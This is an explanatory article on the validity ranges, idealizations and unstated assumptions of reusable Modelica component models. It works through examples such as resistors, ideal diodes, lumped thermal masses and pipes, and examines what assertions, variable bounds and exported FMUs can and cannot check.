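# Validity ranges and hidden assumptions of reusable component models

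## What does it mean for a component model to be valid?

Engineers usually simulate a large machine to predict how it will behave before they build it. They rarely write the simulation from scratch, and instead assemble it from *component models*, which are reusable sets of equations that each describe one part of a system, such as a resistor, a pipe or an electric motor. The author of a component model puts it in a library. Other engineers, who often don't know the author, copy the model, set its parameters (such as the resistance or the length of the pipe) and connect it to other components on a diagram. Software then combines all the components' equations into one large system and solves it.

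Modelica, which dates from 1996, is a freely available language for models of this kind. The Modelica Association's *Modelica Language Specification* (2026) lays down its rules, and the accompanying Modelica Standard Library supplies ready-made components for electrical circuits, rotating machinery, heat transfer and other fields. Components meet at *connectors*. An electrical connector, or pin, carries two variables, a voltage and a current. A resistor has two pins, p and n, and a simple component model of it needs four equations:

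```
v = p.v - n.v;
0 = p.i + n.i;
i = p.i;
v = R * i;
```

Here v is the voltage between the pins and i is the current through the resistor. The second line makes the current entering one pin equal the current leaving the other, and the last line is Ohm's law. When an engineer draws a line from pin p to a pin on a battery, the software adds two equations, one setting the voltages at the two pins equal and one setting the sum of the currents into them to zero. Rotating shafts follow the same pattern, with angles in place of voltages and torques in place of currents.

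None of these equations fixes which variables are inputs and which are outputs. With the same four lines, the software solves for the current when the resistor is connected to a voltage source, and for the voltage when it is connected to a current source. *Component Models*, a chapter of an online Modelica textbook, lists this freedom to connect parts in nearly any arrangement as one of the main advantages of the approach. It also means that whoever writes the resistor model cannot foresee its *context*: the inputs, parameters, surroundings and neighbouring components with which someone will use it.

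### Three ways to get the wrong current

The simulated current through a resistor may differ from the current in the real one because of a solver error. Computers solve most systems of equations approximately, in small time steps, and steps that are too large give a poor approximation. The Modelica specification defines the equations that a result should satisfy "as well as possible" but leaves the method for solving them to the software.

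Or the cause may be a coding error, where the equations in the computer differ from the ones the author intended. *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, by Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, prints an example of such a mismatch in its description of a resistor that warms up as current flows through it. The paper defines the lost power as voltage times current, then makes the rate of warming proportional to voltage times current minus the lost power. As written, the two terms cancel and the temperature never changes. The paper's curve does show the effect of warming, so the error is presumably in the printed text and not in the simulated model.

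The remaining possibility is a model error, in which the software solves the intended equations accurately but the equations do not describe the real resistor in this context. Van Mierlo and colleagues ran two models of one resistor at the same constant voltage. The model that holds the resistor at ambient temperature gave a current just under 0.39 amperes, while the model with self-heating settled just under 0.365 amperes. Smaller time steps would make both figures more precise but would not reduce the difference between them.

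Coding errors, numerical errors and model errors each need a different kind of check. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) uses "code verification" to mean the search for coding errors and "solution verification" to mean estimating the numerical error in a particular result. The search for model errors is validation. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) repeat the field's usual summary that verification is about solving the equations correctly and validation is about solving the correct equations. Verification cannot expose a model error because it does not compare the model with the real system. Zeigler and Sarjoughian (2002) point out in *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V* that even a very detailed model can be badly wrong simply because some of its finely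 resolved parts work differently from their real counterparts.

### Validity needs a property, a context and a tolerance

Every component model contains *idealizations*, deliberate simplifications such as a wire without resistance or a liquid that does not compress. Every component model is therefore false as a complete description of a physical object. An engineer can sensibly ask only whether a model predicts a particular quantity closely enough under particular conditions.

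That question has a compact form. Let c be a context. Let P be the *property of interest*, the quantity that the model is meant to predict. Let Δ be a measure of distance between two values of P, and ε the *tolerance*, the largest distance that the user accepts. The *validity range* V of the model is then the set of contexts in which prediction and reality lie within the tolerance of each other:

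```
V = { c : Δ( P_system(c), P_model(c) ) ≤ ε }
```

If P is a single number, Δ can be the difference between the two values. If P is a curve over time, Δ might be the widest or the average gap between the two curves, and the choice affects the answer. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues, 2023) defines validity using these same elements and argues that a yes or no is often not enough to characterise a model.

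An invented resistor shows why. Let its true resistance rise slightly with temperature T, in degrees Celsius, while the model holds it constant:

```
R_system = 100 * (1 + 0.001 * (T - 20))   ohms
R_model  = 100                            ohms
```

The gap between them is 0.1 ohms for every degree away from 20 °C. Everything else depends on what the user wants to know.

| Property of interest | Tolerance | Temperatures at which the model is valid |
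|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 1 ohm | 10 to 30 °C |
| Resistance | 5 ohms | −30 to 70 °C |
| Current at 10 volts | 1 milliampere | about 10 to 30 °C |
| Current at 1 volt | 1 milliampere | about −71 to 131 °C |
| Change in resistance per degree | 0.05 ohms per degree | none |

The model and the resistor are the same in every row. A looser tolerance widens the validity range fivefold. Lowering the voltage, a change of context, widens it tenfold for the same property and tolerance. The model is valid nowhere for an engineer who wants to use the resistor as a thermometer, because it predicts no change with temperature. A claim that the model is valid is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the property, tolerance and context.

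Measurements on real resistors support this. With a tolerance of 0.1 ohms, Mittal and colleagues found that a constant-resistance model was valid from 31 to 144 °C but not at 180 °C, while a model with a temperature term was valid at every temperature they tested. Van Mierlo and colleagues report that at 50 °C, a model based on Ohm's law predicts the current to within 0.001 amperes from 0 to 48.1 volts. Their paper also gives the tolerance once as 0.1 amperes. The discrepancy matters because the error they plot stays below 0.02 amperes up to 100 volts, so with the looser tolerance, the model would be valid over the whole tested range.

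The formula is hard to apply because it requires P_system(c), the behaviour of the real system, which nobody has measured in most contexts. People often can't test a model in the contexts where they need it. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate this with a glacier in Greenland. Modellers tune the model to the present speed of the ice surface, test it against a decade of change at the line where the ice lifts off the ground, and then use it to forecast the loss of ice by 2100. At each step the physics becomes more complicated and the data scarcer. A resistor is easier to test, but the same problem arises when somebody tests it alone at room temperature and then installs it in a hot enclosure. A *validity frame* explicitly records the model's validity range and the experiments behind it, so users can at least see which contexts were tested.

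### Zeigler's experimental frame

The idea that a model is valid only under specified conditions goes back to the systems theorist Bernard Zeigler and his 1976 textbook *Theory of Modeling and Simulation*. The book's central concept for this purpose is the *experimental frame*, a specification of the conditions under which somebody observes a system or experiments with it. The same frame can apply to the real system and its model, which makes the two comparable.

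Frames depend on purposes, as the book's forest fire example shows. A commander who must decide whether a ridge will be safe for a crew over the next few hours needs the actual wind, fuel and terrain as inputs and a detailed map of the spread as output. A planner who must choose the width of a firebreak needs a wider area, a range of possible weather, and perhaps only a yes or no on whether the fire reached the houses. A model that serves the planner well can be useless to the commander. In *Experimental Frame–System Under Test (EFSUT)* (Zeigler, 2026), the questions therefore come first, then the frames, and only then the simplest model that can answer the questions within each frame.

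A frame typically has a generator, a transducer and an acceptor (Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues, 2023, *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication*). For the resistor, the generator supplies the input, such as a voltage that rises from 0 to 10 volts. The transducer calculates the property of interest from the output, for instance by dividing voltage by current to get the resistance. The acceptor checks during the run whether the experimental conditions hold. If the frame specifies 10 to 30 °C and the resistor reaches 45 °C, the acceptor rejects the run.

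The acceptor checks only whether a run belongs to the experiments that the frame describes, and so whether earlier evidence about the model is relevant to that run. It does not compare the model with reality, so it cannot judge accuracy. It can also test only quantities that are available in the simulation. The constant-resistance model has no temperature variable, so in a simulation built on that model alone, an acceptor cannot check a temperature limit, even if the limit is carefully documented.

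In terms of the formula, a model is valid in a frame when every context that the frame admits lies inside V. A stricter frame admits fewer contexts, so it is easier to find a valid model for it. Zeigler and Sarjoughian also distinguish three levels of agreement between model and system. Replicative validity requires the model to match the system, within tolerance, in all the experiments that the frame allows. Predictive validity also requires it to forecast behaviour not yet observed. Structural validity further requires it to reproduce, step by step and component by component, how the real system moves from one state to the next. A two-terminal black box that gives the right current can pass the replicative test even if its internal physics is wrong, and it may then fail when the components connected to it change.

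### Stated, implied and unnoticed assumptions

The limits of V come from assumptions, some of which are harder for a user to find than others. Some are stated. For example, the documentation gives a temperature range, or the author has written an *assertion*, a condition that the simulation software tests, issuing a warning or an error if it is false.

Other assumptions are implied by the equations. Ohm's law with a constant R implies that the resistor responds instantly, and in the same way to a rapidly alternating voltage as to a steady one, although real resistors also have slight capacitance and inductance. The lines on the diagram also represent assumptions. *Component Models* explains that an electrical connection is equivalent to a perfect short circuit, and a mechanical one to a perfectly rigid shaft without inertia. These assumptions aren't stated, but a reader who knows the physics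 can work them out from the equations.

There are also assumptions that nobody has noticed. Two components close together on a circuit board may disturb each other through their magnetic fields. The four equations of the resistor also imply that this does not happen, but they contain no variable for distance, so readers can easily miss the assumption. Whether an assumption belongs in this group depends on the reader, since one engineer may overlook what is obvious to another.

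In *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005) report a contest they held to see how many of a model's assumptions capable people overlook. The model was very simple: a smooth sphere falls through a fluid under gravity, buoyancy and drag. Nine students and faculty members had two weeks to list the conditions under which it would fail. The organisers gave one example of an assumption, that the sphere's mass stays constant. The pooled list had 29 entries, of which the best contestant had found 21 and the next two 19 and 16. The organisers did not claim that the pooled list was complete, so even the winner may have found a smaller share of the assumptions than 21 out of 29.

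The count of 29 overstates the danger somewhat, because it gives equal weight to every entry, including limits from general relativity and quantum mechanics that few users of a falling-ball model will ever meet. But other entries matter in ordinary use. The model assumes a smooth surface, and the dimples on a golf ball trigger the change from smooth to turbulent flow at a tenth of the Reynolds number (a measure that combines speed, size and viscosity) required on a smooth ball, so the model's drag figures are wrong for a golf ball. A user who simulates one still gets a plausible trajectory and no error message. This is a *silent violation*, the use of a model outside its validity range without any warning. An assertion can prevent it only if someone has already identified the assumption.

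Spiegel and colleagues also noticed that different groups listed different assumptions, and that a group tended to leave out the assumptions its own members shared. A library component's list of assumptions may have the same kind of gap if its author and reviewers all come from the same specialty.

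## What do library components leave out?

The contestants who studied the falling ball had two weeks to examine a very simple model, but an engineer who drags a library component onto a diagram usually sees only an icon, a list of parameters and a page of documentation. The Modelica Standard Library is a good place to examine the models themselves, because anyone can read its source code. The Modelica Association's *Release of Modelica Standard Library Version 4.1.0* (2025) announces 17 new components and states that users can upgrade from version 4.0.0 without converting their models.

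The assumptions behind such components fall into four kinds:

- A bounded variable is a quantity that must stay within limits, such as the power that a resistor turns into heat.
- A neglected effect is a physical process that the equations omit because it is usually small, such as a resistor's capacitance.
- A default parameter is a value that applies unless the user changes it, such as a temperature coefficient of zero.
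- A condition on the surroundings is something that the rest of the model must provide, such as a ground in every electrical circuit.

The kinds overlap, since an effect is often negligible only while some variable stays within bounds. They are still worth separating because users have to look for them in different places. A simulation can compare a bounded variable with its limit if the model calculates that variable. A neglected effect often has no variable to compare. Defaults appear in the parameter list, but users will notice them only if they read the parameters they did not set. To find conditions on the surroundings, users have to look at the whole diagram.

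### The Resistor

The library's Resistor extends Ohm's law with a temperature term:

```
R_actual = R * (1 + alpha * (T - T_ref))
v = R_actual * i
```

OpenModelica's *Resistor*, a documentation page from a free Modelica tool, lists a default of zero for alpha, the fractional change in resistance per degree, so temperature has no effect unless the user sets another value. An early version of the source code, hosted by Linköping University, contains only the equation `R*i = v`. The library's developers added the temperature term in 2009, eleven years after the first version. A default of zero presumably kept the results of older models unchanged, which may be why the developers chose it.

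The Modelica Association's documentation for an older heating resistor gives a range of 1 to 7,000 parts per million per degree for alpha, the temperature coefficient of resistance, in commercial resistors. If the temperature rises by 50 degrees, the default alpha of zero causes an error in resistance of 0.005% at the bottom of that range and 35% at the top.

To model self-heating, the user must set alpha, enable the heat port (the connector through which heat leaves), and connect it to a thermal model. Without the heat port, the resistor stays at a fixed temperature however much power it dissipates. OpenModelica lists that temperature as 20 °C and the reference temperature as 27 °C, so an alpha of 0.004 would lower the resistance by 2.8%. Wolfram's *Resistor* documents the same component, but there the two temperatures are equal by default, so alpha alone has no effect. OpenModelica labels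 the 20 °C value as inherited from a more general component, so its page probably omits the Resistor's override. If the user enables the heat port but leaves alpha at zero, the heat warms the thermal model without affecting the current.

The Resistor component has no power rating. A real 100-ohm resistor rated at a quarter of a watt reaches its limit at 5 volts. At 10 volts it dissipates 1 watt and may burn out, while the simulated one carries 0.1 amperes for as long as the simulation runs. The component calculates the lost power, so a user can compare it with the data sheet, but the only limit the component checks is temperature, through one assertion.

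Capacitance and inductance are missing too. If a resistor of resistance R has a small parallel capacitance C, an alternating voltage of frequency f drives extra current through the capacitance. This current is negligible only while 2πfRC is well below 1. With a capacitance of 0.5 picofarads, that product reaches 1 at about 3.2 gigahertz for a 100-ohm resistor, but at about 3.2 megahertz for a 100,000-ohm one. So leaving out the capacitance can be harmless for one resistor and serious for another in the same radio circuit.

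The documentation allows R to be negative. A negative resistance feeds energy into the circuit, which can be a simple way to model certain amplifiers, but a stray minus sign also turns an ordinary resistor into a power source. These issues can also affect circuits where nobody deliberately placed a Resistor, because Wolfram lists 35 other library components that contain one, including batteries, transformers and motors.

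### Four resistors with one interface

Van Mierlo and colleagues show how to add some of the missing effects. They built four resistor models, each with two electrical connectors and one thermal connector, so a user can swap one for another without redrawing the circuit.

| Model | Heats itself | Has capacitance and inductance |
|---|---|---|
| Ohm's law | No | No |
| High-power | Yes | No |
| High-frequency | No | Yes |
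| High-power, high-frequency | Yes | Yes |

Even the simplest of the four has a temperature term, but it uses the ambient temperature and ignores the resistor's own heat. That omission explains the roughly 6% difference between the two currents in the earlier comparison. The nominal resistance is 250 ohms, so a current of 0.39 amperes implies a supply of about 100 volts and nearly 40 watts of heat. At 1 volt, the same resistor would give off about 4 milliwatts, and the two models would give almost the same current.

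The shared interface makes it easy to start with a simple model and refine it later, but the wiring doesn't show which effects the model includes. Always choosing the most detailed version doesn't solve this, because it needs a thermal time constant, a dissipation factor, a capacitance and an inductance. A user who guesses these values may get a worse prediction than Ohm's law would have given.

### An ideal diode

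A diode conducts current in one direction and blocks it in the other. The library's ideal diode consists of two straight lines, which take this form with the default settings:

```
conducting:  v = Ron * i       Ron  = 0.00001 ohms
blocking:    i = Goff * v      Goff = 0.00001 siemens
```

Both constants would be zero in a perfect diode. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.Electrical.Analog.Interfaces.IdealSemiconductor* explains that in some circuits zero values would cause singularities during switching, meaning the equations would have no unique solution. For example, if two diodes in series both block, nothing determines the voltage at the point between them unless the model includes a small leakage current.

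Whether the leakage is negligible depends on the other currents in the circuit. The default value above, from OpenModelica's *IdealDiode*, makes a blocking diode equivalent to a 100,000-ohm resistor. If an engineer puts this diode in series with a million-ohm resistor and applies 10 volts in the blocking direction, about 9 microamperes flow through it. A perfect diode would pass no current, and a plain wire in its place would pass 10 microamperes.

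The forward threshold voltage also defaults to zero. A real silicon diode loses about 0.7 volts when it conducts, which is 14% of a 5-volt supply but less than 0.2% of a 400-volt one. The component has no parameters for the reverse voltage at which a real diode breaks down, its maximum current, or its recovery time, the short period after switching during which it still conducts backwards. The energy lost in each recovery is roughly the stored charge times the reverse voltage. With 100 nanocoulombs and 400 volts, the average power loss is 2 milliwatts at 50 switchings per second and 4 watts at 100,000.

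A more detailed diode in the library replaces the straight lines with an exponential law, with optional temperature dependence. According to the Modelica Association's *Modelica Electrical Analog Semiconductors*, this law applies only up to a set limit, above which the curve continues as a straight line to avoid numbers too large for the computer to store. The model also omits breakdown, since its formula gives only a small leakage current at any large reverse voltage.

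Ideal switches have a similar problem because they leave out the arc that forms in a real switch and limits the voltage. If an ideal switch with the same off-state conductance interrupts 1 ampere through a coil, the current must continue through the open switch, and the simulated voltage jumps to 100,000 volts. The Modelica Association's *Modelica Electrical Analog Ideal* also lists switches with a simple arc model for such circuits.

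### A quasi-static electrical component

Engineers who study power networks often need the size and phase of an alternating current but not every oscillation. Quasi-static components therefore represent the current by a single complex number I, called a phasor, from which the actual current follows:

```
i(t) = Re( √2 * I * e^(jωt) )        ω = 2πf
```

In a coil of inductance L, the voltage is L times the rate of change of the current. If I itself changes with time, the phasor of that voltage has two terms:

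```
V = L * dI/dt  +  jωL * I
```

Quasi-static models omit the first term. OpenModelica's *Modelica.Electrical.Machines.BasicMachines.QuasiStaticDCMachines* describes this replacement for induction machines and a simpler one for direct-current machines, which sets the rate of change of the current to zero.

The omitted term is small as long as I changes little within a time of 1/ω, about 3 milliseconds at 50 hertz. Switching something on breaks this condition. If a coil of 0.1 henries with a resistance of 1 ohm is connected to a 50-hertz supply just as the voltage crosses zero, the first peak of the current is about 1.9 times the final peak, and the excess takes a few tenths of a second to fade. A quasi-static model gives the final current immediately, which is accurate enough for calculating a day's energy consumption but not for deciding whether a circuit breaker will trip.

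Phasors also require the voltages and currents to be sinusoidal. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.Electrical.QuasiStatic.UsersGuide.Overview* states this restriction and adds that engineers must carefully design any link to a general circuit for the specific application. For instance, a rectifier can draw current in short pulses, which one phasor cannot represent.

### A lumped thermal mass

The HeatCapacitor component models heat storage with a single equation, C · dT/dt = Q, where C is the heat capacity, T the temperature and Q the heat flowing in. Wolfram's *HeatCapacitor* states the assumptions that the whole volume has one temperature and that the heat capacity does not depend on temperature. The component therefore omits heat conduction inside the body.

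Whether that omission matters depends on the Biot number, which compares the temperature difference inside a body with the difference between its surface and the surrounding fluid:

```
Bi = h * Lc / k
```

Here h measures how readily heat passes between surface and fluid, Lc is the body's volume divided by its surface area, and k is the thermal conductivity of the material. Engineers commonly accept a single temperature if Bi is below 0.1. For a plate 20 millimetres thick that loses heat from both faces, Lc is 0.01 metres, and typical values of h and k give these results:

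| Plate and surroundings | h (W/m²K) | k (W/mK) | Bi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium in moving air | 20 | 200 | 0.001 |
| Aluminium in fast-flowing water | 5,000 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Wood in moving air | 20 | 0.15 | 1.3 |

The same aluminium plate meets the criterion in air but fails it in water. In air, the temperature inside the plate evens out in about a second, while the plate takes about 20 minutes to cool substantially. Even in air, a heat pulse lasting a tenth of a second leaves the surface hotter than the core, so a small Biot number does not justify the model for very fast events.

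### A pipe

StaticPipe is a component of Modelica.Fluid, the part of the library for flow in pipes and vessels. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.Fluid.Pipes.StaticPipe* describes it as a straight pipe with a constant cross section that stores no mass or energy, and recommends it for simple connections between vessels or other devices that have storage.

The StaticPipe model stores no energy, so a temperature change at the inlet reaches the outlet at once. In a real pipe 100 metres long, with water moving at 1 metre per second, the change takes 100 seconds to arrive. Leaving out this delay hardly affects an estimate of annual heat use, but it can make a temperature controller look far more stable than it will be in the building.

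The StaticPipe model also omits the inertia of the water. Stopping the same water over 10 seconds raises the pressure by about 0.1 bar. If a valve closes in less than about 0.17 seconds, the time a pressure wave takes to travel along the pipe and back, the surge reaches roughly 12 bar. StaticPipe predicts no surge in either case.

Other assumptions come from the System component, which supplies default settings for a whole fluid model. For example, OpenModelica's *System* lists an ambient temperature of 20 °C, while the HeatCapacitor starts at 25 °C. If an engineer combines the two and keeps both defaults, the simulation starts with a small, unintended heat flow.

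Modelica.Fluid components let fluid flow in both directions by default. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.Fluid.UsersGuide.BuildingSystemModels.CustomizingModel* notes that this makes the equations much more complex, and that a user who knows the direction in advance can switch reversal off to get faster and possibly more robust code. Switching it off also bounds the flow rate. If a pump then stops and water runs back, the simplified equations may take the water's temperature from the wrong end of the pipe.

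Near zero flow, the library changes the physics to help the solver. The flow rate in a turbulent pipe is roughly proportional to the square root of the pressure drop. At zero, the slope of a square root is infinite, so the solver has to take extremely small steps. The library offers a smooth substitute:

```
y = x / (x² + δ²)^0.25        δ = 0.01 by default
```

The Modelica Association's *Modelica.Fluid.UsersGuide.ComponentDefinition.RegularizingCharacteristics* says the regularized function differs from the square root by 0.0025% at x = 1, 0.25% at x = 0.1 and 16% at x = 0.01. By the same formula, the difference reaches 68% at x = 0.001. These percentages do not measure the physical error and may overstate it, because slow flow in a real pipe is laminar and does not follow the square root either.

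Smoothing becomes a problem when a system always operates in the smoothed region. The default threshold in the System component is 0.01 kilograms per second, which is negligible for a city water main, but a laboratory instrument that uses 0.005 kilograms per second never leaves the smoothed region. According to OpenModelica, such fixed thresholds are error prone, and users should consider an option, off by default, that scales them to each component's normal flow.

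The Modelica Association's *Package Modelica.Fluid.UsersGuide* states that the momentum and energy balances hold exactly only between ports of equal diameter. When water flows from one pipe into another of half the diameter, its speed rises from, say, 1 to 4 metres per second and its pressure falls by 0.075 bar. A direct connection between the pipes omits this pressure drop. The guide describes such effects as typically irrelevant where friction or pumps determine the flow, and recommends an explicit fitting where they matter.

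### Why library authors accept these omissions

Modeling more detail takes more computing time. In a resistor with slight capacitance, for example, electrical disturbances fade in less than a nanosecond, while the temperature changes over seconds. A solver that has to follow both may need an enormous number of steps, and most users would see no difference in the result.

Every added effect also needs parameters, which engineers often lack at the start of a project. For this reason, the building systems library described in Berkeley Lab's *Buildings.Fluid.UsersGuide* offers simpler alternatives to the detailed pipe. The user enters only the mass flow and pressure drop at normal operation, which are usually available before the heating and ventilation are designed in detail.

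Some exact formulas are also difficult to solve. A programmer might write the square-root law with one branch for positive values and another for negative values. While the software searches for the moment of the sign change, it keeps the positive branch active, tries to take the square root of a slightly negative number, and fails. Smoothing avoids this failure, but low flow can still slow a simulation badly. *Understanding and Improving Model Performance at Small Mass Flow Rates* (Flesch, Kuhlmann and colleagues) analyses the causes and tests countermeasures. A simpler component does not always make the system easier to solve. Several StaticPipes in a row generally produce a set of nonlinear equations that the software must solve together, and adding storage between the pipes can split it into smaller sets.

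### What the documentation covers

These reasons justify an omission only for users who can find out about it. Omissions are easier to find in the documentation for some of the five components than for others.

| Component | Limits in the documentation | Limits that a reader must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Resistor | Linear law, fixed temperature without a heat port | Power rating, capacitance, inductance |
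| Ideal diode | Small leakage and resistance, no effect of temperature | Breakdown, maximum current, recovery time |
| Quasi-static components | Sinusoidal signals, no electrical transients | How slowly the signals must change |
| HeatCapacitor | Uniform temperature, constant heat capacity | The Biot criterion |
| StaticPipe | No storage, constant cross section, steady flow balances | Temperature delay, pressure surges |

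The documentation names simplifications more reliably than it states when they fail. The HeatCapacitor page lists wood among its typical heat capacities, although a wooden plate of moderate thickness fails the Biot criterion in ordinary moving air. COMSOL's *Theory for the Thermal Capacitor and Thermal Mass Components*, from another simulation package, at least states that a uniform temperature is acceptable only under certain conditions.

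Some warnings are also easy to miss because they are on a different page from the component's own. The restriction to sinusoidal signals is in the overview of the quasi-static library, but OpenModelica's page for *Modelica.Electrical.QuasiStatic.SinglePhase.Basic.Resistor* mentions complex voltages and currents without repeating the restriction. The ideal diode's page refers readers to a more general component for details.

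For anything else, the user has to read the equations. Berkeley Lab's *Modelica Electrical Analog Ideal* prints the version 3.2 source code for the library's ideal thyristor, a diode that conducts only after a trigger signal. The model's parameters are an on-resistance, an off-conductance, a threshold voltage and settings for heat. They do not include a breakdown voltage. A specialist will notice the omission, but a reader who does not know that real thyristors break down has no reason to look for it.

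## What do assertions in a model check, and what do they miss?

A limit in the documentation protects only the users who read it. An assertion puts the limit into the model, so the simulation software can test it in every run. In Modelica it has three parts:

```
assert(condition, message, level)
```

The condition is an expression that is either true or false, such as `T < 400`. The message is text for the user. The level is "error" or "warning" and defaults to "error". As long as the condition is true, nothing happens.

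### Errors and warnings

To advance a simulation, a solver tries values for the next moment, evaluates the equations with them, and accepts or rejects the step. Under the Modelica Association's specification, an assertion at level "error" whose condition is false aborts the current evaluation but not necessarily the simulation. The solver may try again with a shorter step or other values for the unknowns. If it finds no acceptable values, the simulation stops with a message giving the reason.

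A small model in Franke's bug report, *Segmentation fault if assertion fails in FMU*, can illustrate both outcomes. The variable y1 starts at 1 and falls by 2 per second, while y2 starts at 0 and changes at the rate y1. The exact solution is y2 = t − t², which peaks at 0.25 after half a second.

Suppose the author asserts that y2 stays below 0.3. A crude solver that follows the initial slope for 0.4 seconds computes y2 = 0.4, and the assertion fails. If the solver retries with steps of 0.01 seconds, y2 never exceeds about 0.255 and the run succeeds. Franke's own assertion required y2 to stay below 0.1. The exact solution crosses that limit after about 0.113 seconds, so shorter steps would not prevent the failure.

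The retry matters because some equations have no meaning outside their limits. The specification's example is a function that calculates the boiling temperature of a liquid from its pressure. Below the triple-point pressure the liquid cannot exist, so the function has no sensible value to return.

At level "warning", the evaluation continues and the user gets a message. The assertion must not influence the model's behaviour, so the results are the same with or without it. The specification recommends one report when the condition becomes false and another when it becomes true again. It also suggests testing the condition only after accepted steps, which avoids alarms about trial values that the solver discards. A brief violation can then go undetected, for example if the solver takes 10-second steps and the temperature exceeds its limit for 2 seconds between two tests.

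An author can combine the two levels. The specification describes a fluid model that is accurate between 250 and 400 kelvins and still reasonable between 200 and 500. With shortened messages, the assertions look like this:

```
assert(T > 250 and T < 400, "Reduced accuracy", AssertionLevel.warning);
assert(T > 200 and T < 500, "Outside feasible region");
```

| Temperature | Result |
|---|---|
| 300 K | No message |
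| 230 K | Warning, and the run continues |
| 190 K | Error, and the solver must retry or stop |

The two ranges correspond to two tolerances, but the code contains neither tolerance. A user who sees the warning learns that the model has become less accurate, but not by how much or for which fluid property.

### Minimum and maximum values

Authors can also limit a variable when they declare it, for instance with `Real x(min = 0, max = 1)`. The Modelica Association's *Classes, Predefined Types, and Declarations* defines these attributes through an assertion inside the built-in type Real:

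```
assert(min <= value and value <= max, "Variable value out of limit");
```

With no level specified, this assertion defaults to error. The default bounds are the lowest and highest numbers the computer can represent, so a variable without explicit bounds always passes.

Libraries often attach bounds to a type, such as a minimum of 0 K for all temperatures, and every variable of that type inherits them. A bound that must hold for every temperature in a library can exclude only physically impossible values, so it does not show the range in which a particular component is accurate.

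Bounds can also affect where the solver starts. If a variable needs an initial guess and the author has not supplied one, the software uses the permitted value closest to zero, so a minimum of 250 makes the solver start from 250. When the equations have several solutions, the starting point can affect which one the solver finds.

### What simulation tools do with a violation

Tools don't always follow the specification. Casella reported in *OMC accepts invalid values of parameters* that OpenModelica accepted a value of 1 for a parameter with a minimum of 2. It printed a warning and continued the simulation. Casella argued that such a model is invalid and should not run by default. The developers closed the report as fixed, with version 1.13.0 as the target.

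A variable that goes outside its limits can still produce only a warning, as a test log from OpenModelica 1.25 shows for a fluid density below its minimum of zero. Stopping the run at every such violation would have drawbacks too. In OpenModelica's test log *ModelicaTest trunk ModelicaTest.Fluid.TestComponents.Vessels.TestSimpleTank*, a tank starts with a water mass of about −0.0000001 kilograms, although the minimum is zero. That tenth of a milligram is probably numerical noise, and few engineers would want it to stop a run.

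The same run fails after 10 seconds for another reason. The solver cannot converge, and an assertion then reports a water temperature of about −2 × 10¹⁶ kelvins. The message is correct but unhelpful, because the temperature is a result of the failed calculation. An engineer who reads only the last line of the log might look for a heating problem.

Frequent warnings are another problem, because a user who has learned to ignore harmless ones will probably also ignore one that matters. OpenModelica's *ThermoSysPro ThermoSysPro.Examples.SimpleExamples.TestDynamicWaterHeating*, a log for a model from a power plant library, contains repeated warnings at time zero. One concerns a quantity that should lie between 0 and 1 but is −1, and this warning is harmless if −1 is only a placeholder.

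A warning is also hard to act on if it omits the location. In the ticket *Insufficient information about assertion violations*, Casella tested a model with three copies of the same component. OpenModelica warned that x was probably too big, but not in which copy or at what time. About three years later, Casella repeated the tests and found that the messages for changing variables now included the condition and the time. For constant values, the software had simplified the condition before printing it, so the user saw only "false". OpenModelica still printed nothing when a variable returned to its permitted range. The ticket is still open, with the status "accepted", although its last change was about eight years ago.

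### Assertions in exported models

Engineers often exchange compiled models, for example because a supplier wants to keep its equations secret. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for this purpose. The Modelica Association maintains it, and more than 170 tools support it. An exported model, called a Functional Mock-up Unit or FMU, contains program code and a file that lists its variables. The importing software calls functions in the FMU, and each call returns a status. Three of the five possible statuses in FMI 3.0 are relevant to assertions:

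| Status | Are the outputs usable? | What the importing software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes | Continue |
| Discard | No | Retry with other values, or stop |
| Error | No | Stop, or go back to a saved state |

A Modelica warning fits the first status. An assertion at level "error" fits "discard" best, because the importing solver can still try a shorter step. The standard gives violations of minimum and maximum values as an example of when to use "discard".

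The exporting tool has to make this translation, and OpenModelica has had trouble with it. In Franke's test, the failed assertion crashed the program with a segmentation fault (an attempt to access forbidden memory). Franke asked why the FMU did not log a message and return an error instead. Heuermann later reported in *Don't throw / assert / abort inside FMUs* that the square root of a negative number made an FMU throw an exception, although the importing solver could have recovered by trying another value. The developers closed both reports as fixed, the first for version 1.9.1 and the second for 1.16.0.

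Minimum and maximum values have a weaker meaning in an FMU than in Modelica. In FMI 3.0, they indicate to the importing software the region the FMU was designed for, and the FMU should not rely on values staying within them. The standard recommends checking them while a system is being built and prototyped, but allows for real-time systems skipping the checks to save time. A model could therefore pass every check on a desktop computer and later leave its permitted range unnoticed in a real-time simulator with different inputs.

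The recipient of a compiled FMU can read the bounds in the variable list but cannot easily read the assertions inside the code. The log messages also depend on the logging settings. A comment in the standard advises users to treat warnings as errors in production, unless they can safely ignore them.

### Water at 110 °C

Even a tool that handles every assertion perfectly can test only the condition that the author wrote. The library's simplest model of water shows what this means. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.Media.Water.ConstantPropertyLiquidWater* gives the water a constant density of 995.586 kilograms per cubic metre and a constant heat capacity of 4,184 joules per kilogram and degree. The permitted temperatures run from −1 to 130 °C, and the model tests them with this condition, in kelvins:

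```
T >= 272.15 and T <= 403.15
```

The condition does not include pressure, but water's boiling point depends strongly on it: about 46 °C at 0.1 bar, 100 °C at 1 atmosphere (1.013 bar) and 152 °C at 5 bar. A condition on temperature alone therefore accepts some invalid states and rejects some valid ones.

| Temperature | Pressure | Assertion | Real water |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 °C | 1 atmosphere | Passes | Normally ice |
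| 60 °C | 0.1 bar | Passes | Steam |
| 110 °C | 1 atmosphere | Passes | Steam |
| 110 °C | 3 bar | Passes | Liquid |
| 135 °C | 5 bar | Fails | Liquid |

At 1 atmosphere, the model underestimates the heat needed to take a kilogram of water from 100 to 110 °C by a factor of more than 50. The model gives 4,184 × 10 joules, or about 42 kilojoules. Real water must first absorb about 2,257 kilojoules of latent heat, the energy that turns liquid into steam, and warming the steam by 10 degrees takes roughly another 20 kilojoules.

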